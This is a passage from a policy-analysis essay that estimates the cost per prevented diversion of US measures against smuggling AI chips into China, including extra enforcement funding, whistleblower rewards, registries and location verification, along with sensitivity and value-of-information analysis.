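| 50% | 140,000 | $360 |

If preventing a diversion is worth $5,000 to the government, as in the earlier example, the increase costs more than it is worth in the first row and far less than it is worth in the other two.

The cost per chip prevented depends just as much on the size of the flow. When Grunewald and Aird made their proposal, they estimated that a determined effort could get about 5,500 controlled chips into China in 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 150 to 200,000. If 5,500 had been right, preventing a tenth of the flow would have cost about $91,000 per chip. The flow turned out to be about fifty times larger, so the proposal now looks about fifty times more cost-effective.

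### Replacing the guess with a price

An analyst can estimate how much the extra enforcement spending raises the price of a delivered chip and how many fewer chips people buy at that price, instead of guessing the share directly. Both estimates are still assumptions here, but each is easier to check than a single guess about the result.

The delivered price in July 2025 was about $61,000. If the extra enforcement raises it by 10 per cent, or $6,100, and the elasticity of demand is −1, buyers take 10 per cent fewer chips. That prevents 28,000 diversions at an enforcement cost of $1,790 each. If the elasticity is −0.5, the same price increase prevents 14,000 diversions at about $3,570 each.

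With the 2025 inputs (an operating cost of $4,700, an expected penalty of $3,000 and an interception rate of 10 per cent), the break-even formula implies that the interception rate would have to rise to about 19 per cent to raise the price that much. Authorities would have to stop about 29,000 more chips a year before they arrived. That is about seven times the total moved by the network that the Justice Department broke up in December 2025, which was about 4,000 chips. At about $485,000 per position, $50 million pays for roughly 100 people, so each would have to stop about 280 chips a year, or 35 servers. That's ambitious but not absurd for an agency whose agents already have more leads than they can follow.

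Penalties could have the same effect if the expected penalty rose by about $5,500 per chip. Prison alone is unlikely to be enough, since even certain imprisonment would add only $5,000 per chip in the earlier example of a five-person operation handling 2,000 chips. Confiscating the proceeds works better for an operation of that size. If courts take $35,000 per chip from convicted sellers, raising the chance of confiscation from 5 to 21 per cent would be enough.

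The number of chips seized is a poor measure of how many are kept from buyers, because sellers can ship replacements. With an elasticity of −0.5 and an interception rate of 19 per cent, authorities would seize about 32,000 more chips a year, but only 14,000 fewer would reach buyers. Adding the two figures would count some of the effect twice.

The weakest assumption is that higher costs raise prices at all. On the earlier estimates, sellers in 2025 were earning about $7,300 of scarcity rent per chip, so they could absorb an extra cost of $6,100 and keep selling the same quantity at the same price. The $50 million would then reduce sellers' profits without preventing any diversion that year, although lower profits might discourage new sellers later. The price will rise only if the marginal suppliers earn too little rent to absorb the extra cost.

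BIS received $44 million more in 2026 than in 2025, nearly the amount proposed in 2023, and the price of diverted chips in China then rose by much more than 10 per cent. But Chinese demand was growing and Beijing was blocking licensed chips in the same months, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the extra funding.

### Adding what lawful firms spend

So far the calculation includes only government money. When BIS investigates more firms, lawful sellers also spend more to check their customers carefully. Assume that they deliver 10 million lawful AI chips a year and that the increase in BIS's budget leads them to spend another $20 on each. Few buyers of a $40,000 chip would notice an extra 0.05 per cent, but the total is $200 million, four times the budget increase.

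The table combines this with the two elasticities and adds a more pessimistic case in which the price rises by only 2 per cent.

| Price increase | Elasticity | Chips prevented | Cost per chip, BIS only | Cost per chip, with private checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 28,000 | $1,790 | $8,930 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 14,000 | $3,570 | $17,860 |
| 2% | −1 | 5,600 | $8,930 | $44,640 |
| 2% | −0.5 | 2,800 | $17,860 | $89,290 |

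The first row has 357 lawful chips for every diversion prevented, so each dollar that a control adds to every lawful sale adds $357 to the cost of preventing one diversion. At $5 per lawful chip, private checks already cost as much as the whole budget increase. A small charge on every sale can therefore matter more than anything in the agency's budget, and an estimate that counts only government spending can be wrong by a factor of five.

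Delay costs more. If the extra checks hold up one lawful chip in twenty for a week, at the earlier figure of about $300 per chip, the delay adds $150 million, or another $5,400 per chip prevented.

Limiting the checks to a million chips going to riskier destinations would cut the private cost to $20 million and the cost per chip prevented to $2,500, as long as evaders didn't buy elsewhere.

The private checks may be responsible for most of the price increase, so an analyst shouldn't conclude that BIS could prevent the same 28,000 diversions for $50 million without them.

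### What evaders pay

At the higher price, buyers of diverted chips pay an extra $6,100 for each of the 252,000 chips they still get, or about $1.5 billion altogether. Their total spending barely changes, because they no longer buy the other 28,000. Washington may see the extra $1.5 billion, which is six times what BIS and lawful firms spend, as a second benefit.

But only part of the $1.5 billion is a cost of evasion. The rest is scarcity rent, which is profit for the smugglers. If one third of the $1.5 billion is scarcity rent, smugglers as a group earn an extra $500 million from the crackdown, and the other $1 billion covers their higher costs.

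The split hardly matters to a US official who cares only about how many chips arrive. For an analyst adding up costs worldwide, it can change the sign of the answer. Evasion cost about $13,100 per delivered chip in 2025. If the whole price increase is a real cost, that rises to $19,200, and evaders spend $1.2 billion more than before even though they deliver fewer chips. Together with the $250 million from BIS and lawful firms, that comes to about $51,000 per chip prevented. If the whole increase is profit, the cost of evasion stays at $13,100 per chip. Evaders then spend about $370 million less because they deliver 28,000 fewer chips, and the world as a whole uses up fewer resources than before the crackdown. (Neither figure includes the value of the chips to the buyers who go without them.)

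### Rewards for whistleblowers

Some proposals are meant to improve enforcement at almost no cost to the government. The best known would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fine. Grunewald and Fist expect such rewards to pay for themselves, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* on the main bill to create them states that the bill would need no new appropriations.

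That bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, passed the U.S. Senate on May 20, 2026. A month later Kean (2026), in *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, proposed adding a version of it to a House bill. Under the Senate's text, a person whose original information leads to a fine can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the amount collected, and foreigners are eligible. BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and must open an investigation if it is. Fines from these cases go into a fund that pays the awards and the cost of handling reports. Once BIS has paid all outstanding awards, it may also spend the money on general export enforcement, and the Treasury gets whatever remains at the end of each year.

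The start-up costs are the first problem. Grunewald (2025) argues in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that BIS already collects enough in penalties to get the programme going within a year or two. But the version the Senate passed puts only fines from whistleblowers' cases into the fund, so BIS couldn't use its ordinary penalties. Until the first such fine arrives, which could take years, BIS would have to pay for staff, a reporting website and publicity out of its existing budget. In one of the best-known cases under a similar programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016, and the three whistleblowers received $83 million two years later.

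The SEC's record is the main evidence that whistleblower rewards pay for themselves. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Since each award is 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty, the penalties totalled about $7 billion to $22 billion. The SEC would have collected some of that money anyway, because it would have discovered some of the violations without help. Grunewald describes the effect on lawbreaking as understudied, although existing research suggests that the programme has reduced accounting fraud and deterred insider trading.

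BIS needs a modest amount in extra fines to break even. Suppose 25 people run the programme at $400,000 each, or $10 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that up to 25 extra experts for BIS, along with some reports, would cost about that much in a typical year. If awards average 20 per cent of fines, tips have to bring in an extra $12.5 million a year to cover both staff and awards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts BIS's median annual penalties since 2011 at $29 million, so penalties would have to rise by about 43 per cent in a typical year. Grunewald puts the median since 1996 at only $13 million, in which case they would have to nearly double.

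Recent totals are much higher. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology and China in the twelve months to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). More than four fifths of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, two large American companies that sell chipmaking equipment and design software. Companies of that kind can pay, but many of the businesses that divert AI chips are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and BIS may be unable to collect much from them.

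This reduces both the revenue and the incentive to report. A $100 million shipment could lead to a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. If the reseller has only $2 million that BIS can reach, the award falls to between $200,000 and $600,000. For an employee on the $32,000 salary that Grunewald and Aird assumed, that is still 6 to 19 years' pay, which is probably enough to persuade many people to report. If BIS collects nothing, the employee gets no award despite having risked their job.

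The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to bring in less than $500,000 of extra revenue through 2036, because very few additional people would face penalties. That forecast doesn't apply directly to a programme designed to produce tips, but it's a reason not to assume that stricter enforcement always raises money.

### The cost of rewards per chip prevented

Whether the Treasury makes money is a separate question from what the programme costs per chip prevented, which can be estimated with the same steps as before. Rewards mainly raise the expected penalty, and they have to raise it by about $550 per chip to increase the delivered price by 1 per cent, or $610. If exposed sellers forfeit $35,000 per chip, raising the chance of exposure by 1.6 percentage points is enough. Large operations are the most vulnerable because more workers could report them. If each worker has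 a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, an operation with 7 workers has a 7 per cent chance of being reported, and one with 24 workers has a 21 per cent chance.

With an elasticity of −1, a 1 per cent price increase prevents 2,800 diversions. The table uses invented figures for everything except the staff rate.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| BIS staff | 25 people at $400,000 | $10 million |
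| Stronger checks by lawful firms | $2 on each of 10 million chips | $20 million |
| Dealing with unfounded reports | 200 reports at $50,000 each | $10 million |

The total cost is $40 million, or about $14,300 per chip prevented. This excludes the awards because they are transfers. If tips bring in an extra $29 million of fines each year and BIS pays out 20 per cent of that in awards, the government still comes out $13 million ahead, because firms bear three quarters of the cost and violators pay the fines.

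On these assumptions, rewards cost more per chip than the $50 million budget increase does when the elasticity is −1 and private checks are included. Rewards would cost less if they raised the price by 2 per cent instead of 1, but nobody has good evidence for either number.

The best size for a reward also depends on the risk of false reports. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) shows that the best reward first rises with this risk and then drops to zero. A firm that may be accused even when it obeys the law gains less by obeying. Suppose a violation is worth $1 million and a reported firm loses $10 million. If honest firms face a 2 per cent chance of a false report, violators must face more than a 12 per cent chance of being reported to be deterred. If honest firms face a 10 per cent chance, violators must face more than 20 per cent, which requires a larger reward. If the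 risk of false reports is high enough, a reward large enough to deter violations would attract so many of them that it would be better to offer none.

The Senate's bill has some protection against this. To receive an award, whistleblowers must submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS can bar people who repeatedly make reports that aren't credible. The bill does not include the $1 million minimum that Grunewald and Fist suggested to keep BIS from being overwhelmed by reports of trivial violations.

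Only additional tips count as a benefit of the new programme, since some would come in without it. The 2025 arrests in Singapore over $390 million of servers, for example, followed an anonymous tip. The US Treasury also has a reward programme for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, which already covers some chip cases, though a BIS penalty alone doesn't qualify for an award. If BIS would have received a tip anyway, the new award just moves money from the Treasury to the informant.

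The fund could also influence which cases BIS chooses. Because BIS may keep leftover fines for general enforcement, it would have a reason to pursue a solvent American company with a paperwork violation rather than a foreign reseller that moved more chips but can't pay. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's core work, because BIS might otherwise pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue.

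### Ranking the measures

An analyst who wants to rank measures needs to know what each costs over the same period and how many chips it would stop from being diverted. Costs are easier to find. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, one of the few systematic comparisons of effectiveness, rates on-site inspections and signal-based location checks high, customer checks medium, and checks of export documents low. These ratings help an analyst choose between measures of similar cost, but "high" could mean stopping 5 per cent of diverted chips or 50 per cent.

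One solution is to work backwards from what a prevented diversion is worth. The table shows how many chip diversions each measure has to prevent to cost no more than $5,000 per chip. The costs come from the examples in this section and the earlier ones on hardware.

| Measure | Annual cost | Chips it must prevent | Share of 2025 diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of a million exported chips | $10 million | 2,000 | 0.7% |
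| 25 more experts at BIS | $10 million | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Location verification for a million chips | $16 million | 3,200 | 1.1% |
| Whistleblower rewards | $40 million | 8,000 | 2.9% |
| $50 million for BIS, with private checks | $250 million | 50,000 | 18% |

People who disagree about how well a measure works may still agree that it would prevent more than 1 per cent of diversion. Preventing that much would justify a registry or location verification, but not the budget increase with private checks on every lawful sale. The comparison is a little unfair to the budget increase, because some other measures would also lead firms to spend more and the table includes that cost only for rewards.

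When estimates of the effect exist, analysts usually start with the measure that costs least per chip kept from being diverted. They should then recalculate that cost for the other measures, because two measures may prevent the same diversions. The next table uses the same costs as before, with invented effects.

| Measure | Chips prevented alone | Cost per chip | Extra chips after location verification | Cost per extra chip |
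|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | 28,000 | $570 | | |
| Registry | 14,000 | $710 | 4,000 | $2,500 |
| 25 more experts | 7,000 | $1,430 | 6,000 | $1,670 |

On its own, the registry is twice as good value as the experts. Once location verification is running, it already reveals most of the missing chips that the registry would, so the experts become the better second choice. The first column adds up to 49,000 prevented diversions, but location verification and the registry together prevent only 32,000.

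The ranking changes only if the overlap is large. If the registry worked independently of location verification, it would prevent 5 per cent of the remaining 252,000 diversions, or 12,600, at about $790 each, and would keep its place. The analyst therefore needs to know whether two measures rely on the same information, such as a chip's location, or on different information, such as its location and an employee's tip.

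Analysts should also divide large programmes into parts before ranking them. If the second half of the $50 million increase prevents only 7,000 of the 28,000 diversions, it costs $3,570 per chip, and that money may be better spent on something else. Where measures affect different chips, cost per H100-equivalent is a better basis for ranking, because a diverted B200 gives the buyer about 2.5 times as much computing power as a diverted H100.

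A ranking can also undervalue measures that depend on each other. Inspectors can only tell that chips are missing from a site if they have a record of which chips should be there, and that record is of little use if nobody checks it. Suppose a registry alone costs $10 million and prevents the diversion of 1,000 chips, while inspections alone cost $10 million and prevent the diversion of 2,000. An official with a limit of $4,000 per chip would reject both, because the registry costs $10,000 per chip and inspections cost $5,000. But if the two together prevent the diversion of 10,000 chips, they cost $2,000 per chip, which is within the limit. Whistleblower rewards and investigators may be another such pair, since BIS can't act on more tips without people to investigate them. Measures like these need a joint entry in the ranking, with their combined cost and an estimate of the diversions they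 prevent together.

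## Checking whether the result can be trusted

The estimate that another $50 million a year for BIS would prevent 28,000 diversions, at about $1,790 each, depends on several numbers that nobody has measured. An analyst can find out which of these numbers would change the decision if they were wrong, even without being able to replace them all with better ones.

### Varying one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis varies one input across its plausible range while holding the others at their central values. The central case here has 280,000 diverted chips, a 10 per cent increase in their price, an elasticity of −1 and no cost to private firms. As before, preventing a diversion is worth $5,000.

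| Input | Range | Cost per chip prevented | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted in 2025 | 751,000 to 110,000 | $670 to $4,550 | No |
| Elasticity of demand | −1.5 to −0.5 | $1,190 to $3,570 | No |
| Price increase | 15% to 2% | $1,190 to $8,930 | Yes, below 3.6% |
| Private checks per lawful chip | $0 to $20 | $1,790 to $8,930 | Yes, above $9 |

The first range is Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, and the others are guesses. Researchers have mostly studied the number of diverted chips, but the spending is worthwhile at both ends of that range. They have studied the price increase and the private checks far less, and either could reverse that conclusion.

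The result depends on how much the government values preventing a diversion. If that value were $3,000 instead of $5,000, the spending would be worthwhile only if evaders diverted more than about 167,000 chips a year, so the number of diverted chips would then matter.

The first row also assumes that the money prevents 10 per cent of diversion, however much there is. This is reasonable for a measure that makes every diverted chip more expensive, but a team of investigators may have time for only a fixed number of cases. If $50 million pays for work that prevents 28,000 diversions whatever the total, the cost per diversion prevented stays at $1,790 across Epoch's whole range, but the share prevented falls from 25 per cent at the low end to less than 4 per cent at the high end.

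### Inputs that move together

Changing one input at a time can miss a combination that changes the decision. Neither 110,000 diverted chips nor an elasticity of −0.5 changes it alone, but with both, the money prevents only 5,500 diversions, at about $9,090 each.

The likelihood of such a combination depends on whether the inputs share a cause. If two inputs each have a 10 per cent chance of being that bad, both will be bad in one case in a hundred when they are unrelated, but could be bad in as many as one in ten when one cause drives both.

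Several inputs in the cost model are linked. When authorities discover only a small share of diversions, the known cases understate the number of diverted chips, and sellers face a lower expected penalty. A simulation that draws the detection rate and the expected penalty separately will include many implausible cases, such as sellers who are almost never discovered but expect heavy punishment. The analyst should draw the detection rate first and calculate the expected penalty from it.

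A similar link affects Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which adds up the periods before, during and after the restriction on H20 sales. Suppose evaders divert either 50,000 or 150,000 chips in each period, with equal probability. If the periods are independent, the total has a one in eight chance of reaching 450,000, because a low number in one period usually offsets a high number in another. If all three depend on the same market conditions, the chance is one in two. Epoch therefore multiplies the numbers for all three periods by the same random factor, which has a 90% chance of falling between about 0.44 and 2.3. Without this factor, the estimate for 2025 would look more certain than the one for 2024 only because Epoch split the year into periods.

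### Where blocked buyers go

A buyer who can't get a diverted chip may find computing power elsewhere, so preventing a diversion doesn't necessarily reduce the buyer's computing power. The analyst needs to estimate how much of the lost computing power buyers replace.

Some buyers turn to another smuggler when authorities shut theirs down. An estimate based on price and elasticity already allows for this, because it measures how many fewer chips buyers take from all sellers combined, but an estimate based on operations shut down does not. If authorities close an operation that moved 40,000 chips a year and its rivals supply 30,000 more a year, they have prevented only 10,000 diversions a year.

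Foreign rental is a full substitute for many companies, because it gives them computing power that China would not otherwise have. The remote access rule of November 2026 weakens that substitute. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to bring protection against remote use into line with the controls on shipments. An analyst should therefore use a lower rental share for 2027 than for 2025. But some Chinese companies may also use their own chips abroad. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved company may buy up to about 100,000 H200s under US licences, and that most of the chips have to stay outside mainland China.

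Domestic chips are harder to assess. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and fewer in 2026, because it was using up its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They thought Chinese factories would make only enough of this memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Chip production may have been higher if those factories improved faster than expected or Huawei obtained more memory abroad.

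If memory does limit production, a company that buys Huawei chips instead of diverted ones takes them from another Chinese customer, so China as a whole has not replaced the lost chips. Over several years, higher demand may lead Huawei and its suppliers to build more factories, whose output would make up for the loss. Domestic chips can also be a poor substitute for particular tasks. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of the next model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company.

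The same limit applies to weaker Nvidia chips that are still lawful to sell. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their requests, so another order for a million cards would add few chips, if any. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that buyers have also used gaming cards for AI. This adds to China's AI computing power, unlike buying a second-hand AI chip from another Chinese company.

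More efficient software is the remaining substitute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because developers can get more out of the chips they have. It cites DeepSeek, which built a strong model cheaply through better memory management and synthetic data. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

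Only improvements that the control causes should count as substitution. If a laboratory would have doubled its efficiency anyway, losing a tenth of its chips still leaves it with a tenth less capability than it would have had. If the shortage leads it to find a further 5 per cent in efficiency, it has 0.9 × 1.05 = 94.5 per cent of that capability, so it has replaced almost half of the loss. American developers can also use methods that Chinese companies publish, which reduces any relative gain.

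The 28,000 diversions prevented represent 48,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch's average for 2025. The table uses invented shares to show how much of this compute China might replace within a year.

| Where buyers turn | Share of lost computing sought there | Part that is new to China | H100-equivalents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rental | 25% | All | 12,000 |
| Chinese chips | 25% | None | 0 |
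| Weaker Nvidia chips and gaming cards | 10% | Half | 2,400 |
| More efficient software | 5% | All | 2,400 |
| Nowhere | 35% | None | 0 |

China replaces 16,800 of the 48,000 H100-equivalents, or 35 per cent, so the control denies it the other 31,200. The $50 million cost comes to about $1,040 per H100-equivalent before accounting for substitution. Dividing that by one minus the share replaced raises it to $1,600. If Huawei could fill every extra order, the share replaced would rise to 60 per cent and the cost to $2,600.

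If the government's $5,000 is the value of computing power that is actually denied, the spending in the central case stops being worthwhile once China replaces more than 64 per cent of the loss. China could replace that much over several years, so a programme that looks worthwhile in its first year may not look worthwhile in its fifth.

### The H20 restriction of 2025

Buyers can also switch from lawful chips to diverted ones. Grunewald and Aird predicted in 2023 that smuggling would increase when the lawful supply of AI chips in China fell. The US restriction on H20 sales from April to July 2025 was a chance to test this prediction.

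Between the H20's launch in 2024 and its restriction, China imported almost $18 billion of the chips. By Epoch AI's count, that is about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 44,000 per quarter over five quarters. The Financial Times reported that sellers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the quarterly average for H20 imports.

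We can't conclude that diverted chips replaced all the missing H20s. Epoch's estimate for 2024 implies that an average of 40,000 H100-equivalents were already being diverted each quarter, so evaders would probably have moved many of these chips anyway. Nvidia's B200 was also reaching the unofficial market for the first time, and buyers might have wanted it even if plenty of H20s had been on sale. Epoch's figures can't settle the question because they partly reflect its assumptions about those months.

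Better evidence comes from July, when demand for diverted chips seemed to fall as Washington allowed H20 sales again. Grunewald and Aird's prediction implies that this demand rises when lawful supply is cut and falls when it returns. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, which should have pushed demand back up, but Epoch found it unclear whether sales of diverted chips recovered.

The episode is fair evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size. An analyst could account for the effect by assuming that diverted chips replace some share of any lost lawful supply. If that share is a quarter, cutting lawful sales by 44,000 H100-equivalents leads to 11,000 more being diverted, so China loses a net 33,000, before counting any other substitution.

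### The debate over lawful sales

If cutting lawful supply raises diversion, allowing lawful sales and taxing them should reduce it. With a 25 per cent tariff, a $40,000 H200 costs a Chinese buyer $50,000. Evasion adds an estimated $13,100 per delivered chip in 2025, so a smuggler has to charge at least $53,100. Buyers who qualify for the lawful chip would have no reason to pay that, and the US Treasury would collect $10,000 per chip instead of a smuggler earning a profit.

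Raising the tariff to 35 per cent would bring the lawful price to $54,000 and make evasion competitive again, so a low tariff discourages evasion better than a high one.

Diverted chips have lately been offered for far more than 25 per cent above the US price. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, a markup of five to six times. These are asking prices, and actual sale prices may have been lower. The markup exists because buyers have no lawful source. If they could buy as many B300s as they wanted at the US price plus a 25 per cent tariff, few would pay much more for a diverted one. The volume of lawful sales therefore matters more than the tariff.

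Opponents of lawful sales reply that the sales give China the computing power the controls are meant to deny, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose China admits 100,000 licensed H200s and its companies therefore buy 40,000 fewer diverted H100-equivalents. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent, China still ends up with 60,000 more. The total could stay the same only if every lawful chip displaced an equally powerful diverted one, which is unlikely because companies buy more when supply grows and prices fall. Licensed H200s also can't replace diverted chips for a military laboratory that BIS would refuse a license, or for a company that needs the newer B300.

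Supporters of lawful sales therefore need a different benefit to justify the extra computing power. Smuggling networks would earn less, US officials would know more about who has the chips, and Huawei would lose orders that help pay for its next generation of chips. The cost model can estimate the extra computing power, at 60,000 H100-equivalents, but whether these benefits justify it is a judgement about security.

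The H200 policy should have tested both arguments, but Beijing has admitted too few of the chips for it to do so yet. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies have received about 10,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A July report in the technology publication The Information suggested that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000. The roughly 60,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter before it stopped shipping provide an eighth of the computing power that Epoch thinks evaders diverted in 2025.

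The H200 has become scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At the exchange rate used for the other prices, that is about $105,000 per chip, more than twice the lawful price of $50,000. Chinese import limits cause much of this gap, so an analyst who treated all of it as the cost of evading US controls would overstate the effect of those controls.

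### Buyers who ignore the price

Estimates based on elasticity assume that some buyers give up when diverted chips become more expensive. A company that rents out computing probably will, because it can calculate when a chip stops being profitable, but a military laboratory with orders to build a particular system may keep buying.

Suppose such buyers take a fifth of all diverted chips, or 56,000 a year, and will pay any price. If the price rises by 10 per cent and other buyers' demand has an elasticity of −1, the $50 million prevents 22,400 diversions instead of 28,000. The cost per prevented diversion rises from $1,790 to $2,230, which looks like a small correction.

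The correction is large if the government cares who gets the chips. This example assumes that keeping a chip from one of these laboratories is worth $50,000, and keeping one from an ordinary company is worth $1,000. The benefit would be about $302 million if both kinds of buyer reduced their purchases by 10 per cent, but $22 million if only the companies did, which is less than half of what the programme costs. The analyst can't see this difference in the average cost per chip, and so should estimate each group's response separately.

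State buyers also differ in how they respond to higher prices. A buyer with a fixed target of 56,000 chips still gets them all but pays an extra $342 million. If the buyer instead has a fixed budget of $3.4 billion, it gets about 5,100 fewer chips, which is almost exactly how a company with a price elasticity of −1 would respond.

Nobody has published an estimate of how Chinese state buyers respond. Beijing has held up the H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that the government as a whole isn't trying to obtain every Nvidia chip at any price. A particular military programme could still have different priorities. Grunewald and Aird listed politics within the Chinese party-state as a factor that would affect smuggling, but weren't sure whether it would raise or lower the total.

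If the most worrying buyers ignore price, enforcement has to limit how many chips sellers can deliver. Even that is hard to make work, because a buyer with enough money will outbid companies for the chips that still arrive.

### How an earlier forecast turned out

Another way to judge how far to trust an estimate is to check how similar estimates have performed. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about fifty times Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast of 5,500 chips and above the top of their 95 per cent interval (150 to 200,000).

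Grunewald and Aird's forecast applied only if people linked to the Chinese state, or tolerated by it, attempted large-scale smuggling and the United States added no new countermeasures. The scale of the known cases suggests that large-scale smuggling took place, but not that the state was behind it. The second condition was not met, because BIS tightened its rules within weeks and later received more money. Those changes should have lowered the total, so they can't explain why it was so much higher than the forecast.

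The forecast also gave about a 20 per cent chance of more than 25,000 chips. That figure and the published interval fit a lognormal distribution. If the forecast followed that distribution, the chance of at least 110,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch's range, was only about 1 in 20, and the chance of 280,000 or more was about 1 in 60.

However, the comparison is with a later estimate, not a count. Epoch's range implies a chance of more than one in four that the true figure is below 200,000, which would put it inside the 2023 interval. Grunewald and Aird also thought that only hundreds of chips had entered China in 2023, and they correctly expected the number to grow.

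Their method has one likely source of error. Their two scenarios gave 14,000 chips for a few large orders and 1,500 for many small ones. They combined these with other considerations in their overall forecast, including a general sense that smuggling many chips is harder than it seems. That caution moved the forecast in the wrong direction. An analyst with similar doubts today might do better to widen the range than to lower the central estimate.

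Officials who saw only the median would also have made a worse decision. At the median of 5,500 diverted chips, spending $50 million to prevent a tenth of them looked too expensive, at about $91,000 per chip. At 200,000, the top of the interval, it would have cost $2,500 per chip and been worth funding. One forecast is not enough to calculate how wide future ranges should be, but it is a good reason to check both ends of the range before making a decision.

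### What better information is worth

More research sometimes isn't worth the money. The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision improves the outcome on average. If the official would make the same choice whatever the research found, that value is zero.

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the $50 million would prevent 10 per cent or 1 per cent of 280,000 diversions. At $5,000 per diversion, the first result is worth $140 million and the second $14 million. After subtracting the cost, the choices are as follows:

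| Choice | If it prevents 10% | If it prevents 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the money now | +$90 million | −$36 million | +$27 million |
| Don't spend it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the answer first | +$90 million | 0 | +$45 million |

If the official does no further research, they should spend the money. Knowing the answer in advance would raise the average outcome from $27 million to $45 million, so the official should pay up to $18 million to learn it.

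Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time is worth only $5.4 million. One that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the programme would still have a positive average value after a discouraging result, and the official would fund it anyway.

### Which measurement to buy first

In the central case, a better count of diverted chips would not change the decision, because the programme is worthwhile anywhere in Epoch AI's range. But if the analyst includes $200 million of private checks, the programme costs $250 million and is worth funding only if evaders divert more than 500,000 chips a year. Epoch's range implies roughly a one in six chance of that. If the number in those cases averages 700,000, the programme's average net gain is $100 million, so learning the true number is worth up to a sixth of that, or about $17 million.

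A chip registry with random inspections would reduce the uncertainty in this number more than any other measurement now under discussion, and on the earlier assumptions it would cost about $10 million a year. If all 280,000 diverted chips came from a million registered ones, inspectors who checked 300 random servers would find about 84 missing. They could then be 95 per cent confident that evaders had diverted between about 230,000 and 330,000 registered chips. This range is about a sixth as wide as Epoch's for 2025, because inspectors would observe the share of missing servers directly instead of assuming a detection rate.

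The result would cover only registered chips, and evaders might switch to unregistered ones. A missing server also isn't necessarily in China. If an operator refuses a visit, the analyst shouldn't drop that server from the sample, because operators with something to hide are the most likely to refuse. If 84 servers are missing and operators refuse access to another 30, the true share missing could be from 28 to 38 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

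A registry can't by itself show how many diversions another $50 million prevents. To find out, BIS could apply the stricter enforcement to a random half of distributors for a year and compare the share of servers that go missing in each half. The difference would be small. If enforcement cut the missing share by a tenth, from 28 to 25.2 per cent, inspectors would have to visit about 3,900 servers in each half to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. At $5,000 each, the 7,800 visits would cost $39 million, more than twice what a perfect answer would be worth if it guided only one year's budget. If it guided five years of spending, it could be worth up to $90 million, which would justify the trial.

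Location verification would make such a trial much cheaper, because it can check every registered server remotely. But evaders might switch from the strictly enforced distributors to the others. If 2,000 diversions moved this way, the strictly enforced group would have 2,000 fewer and the other group 2,000 more, so the trial would show a difference of 4,000 even though enforcement had prevented none. Assigning whole countries to each group would reduce this problem, but it would leave far fewer units to compare.

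It makes sense to start with the cost of private checks, which is much easier to measure and can change the decision on its own. BIS could ask 30 exporters for their spending before and after a rule change and pay auditors to examine the accounts, which would cost $600,000 at $20,000 per firm. A rough estimate might be enough, because the auditors would only need to establish whether the extra cost was clearly above or below $9 per lawful chip.
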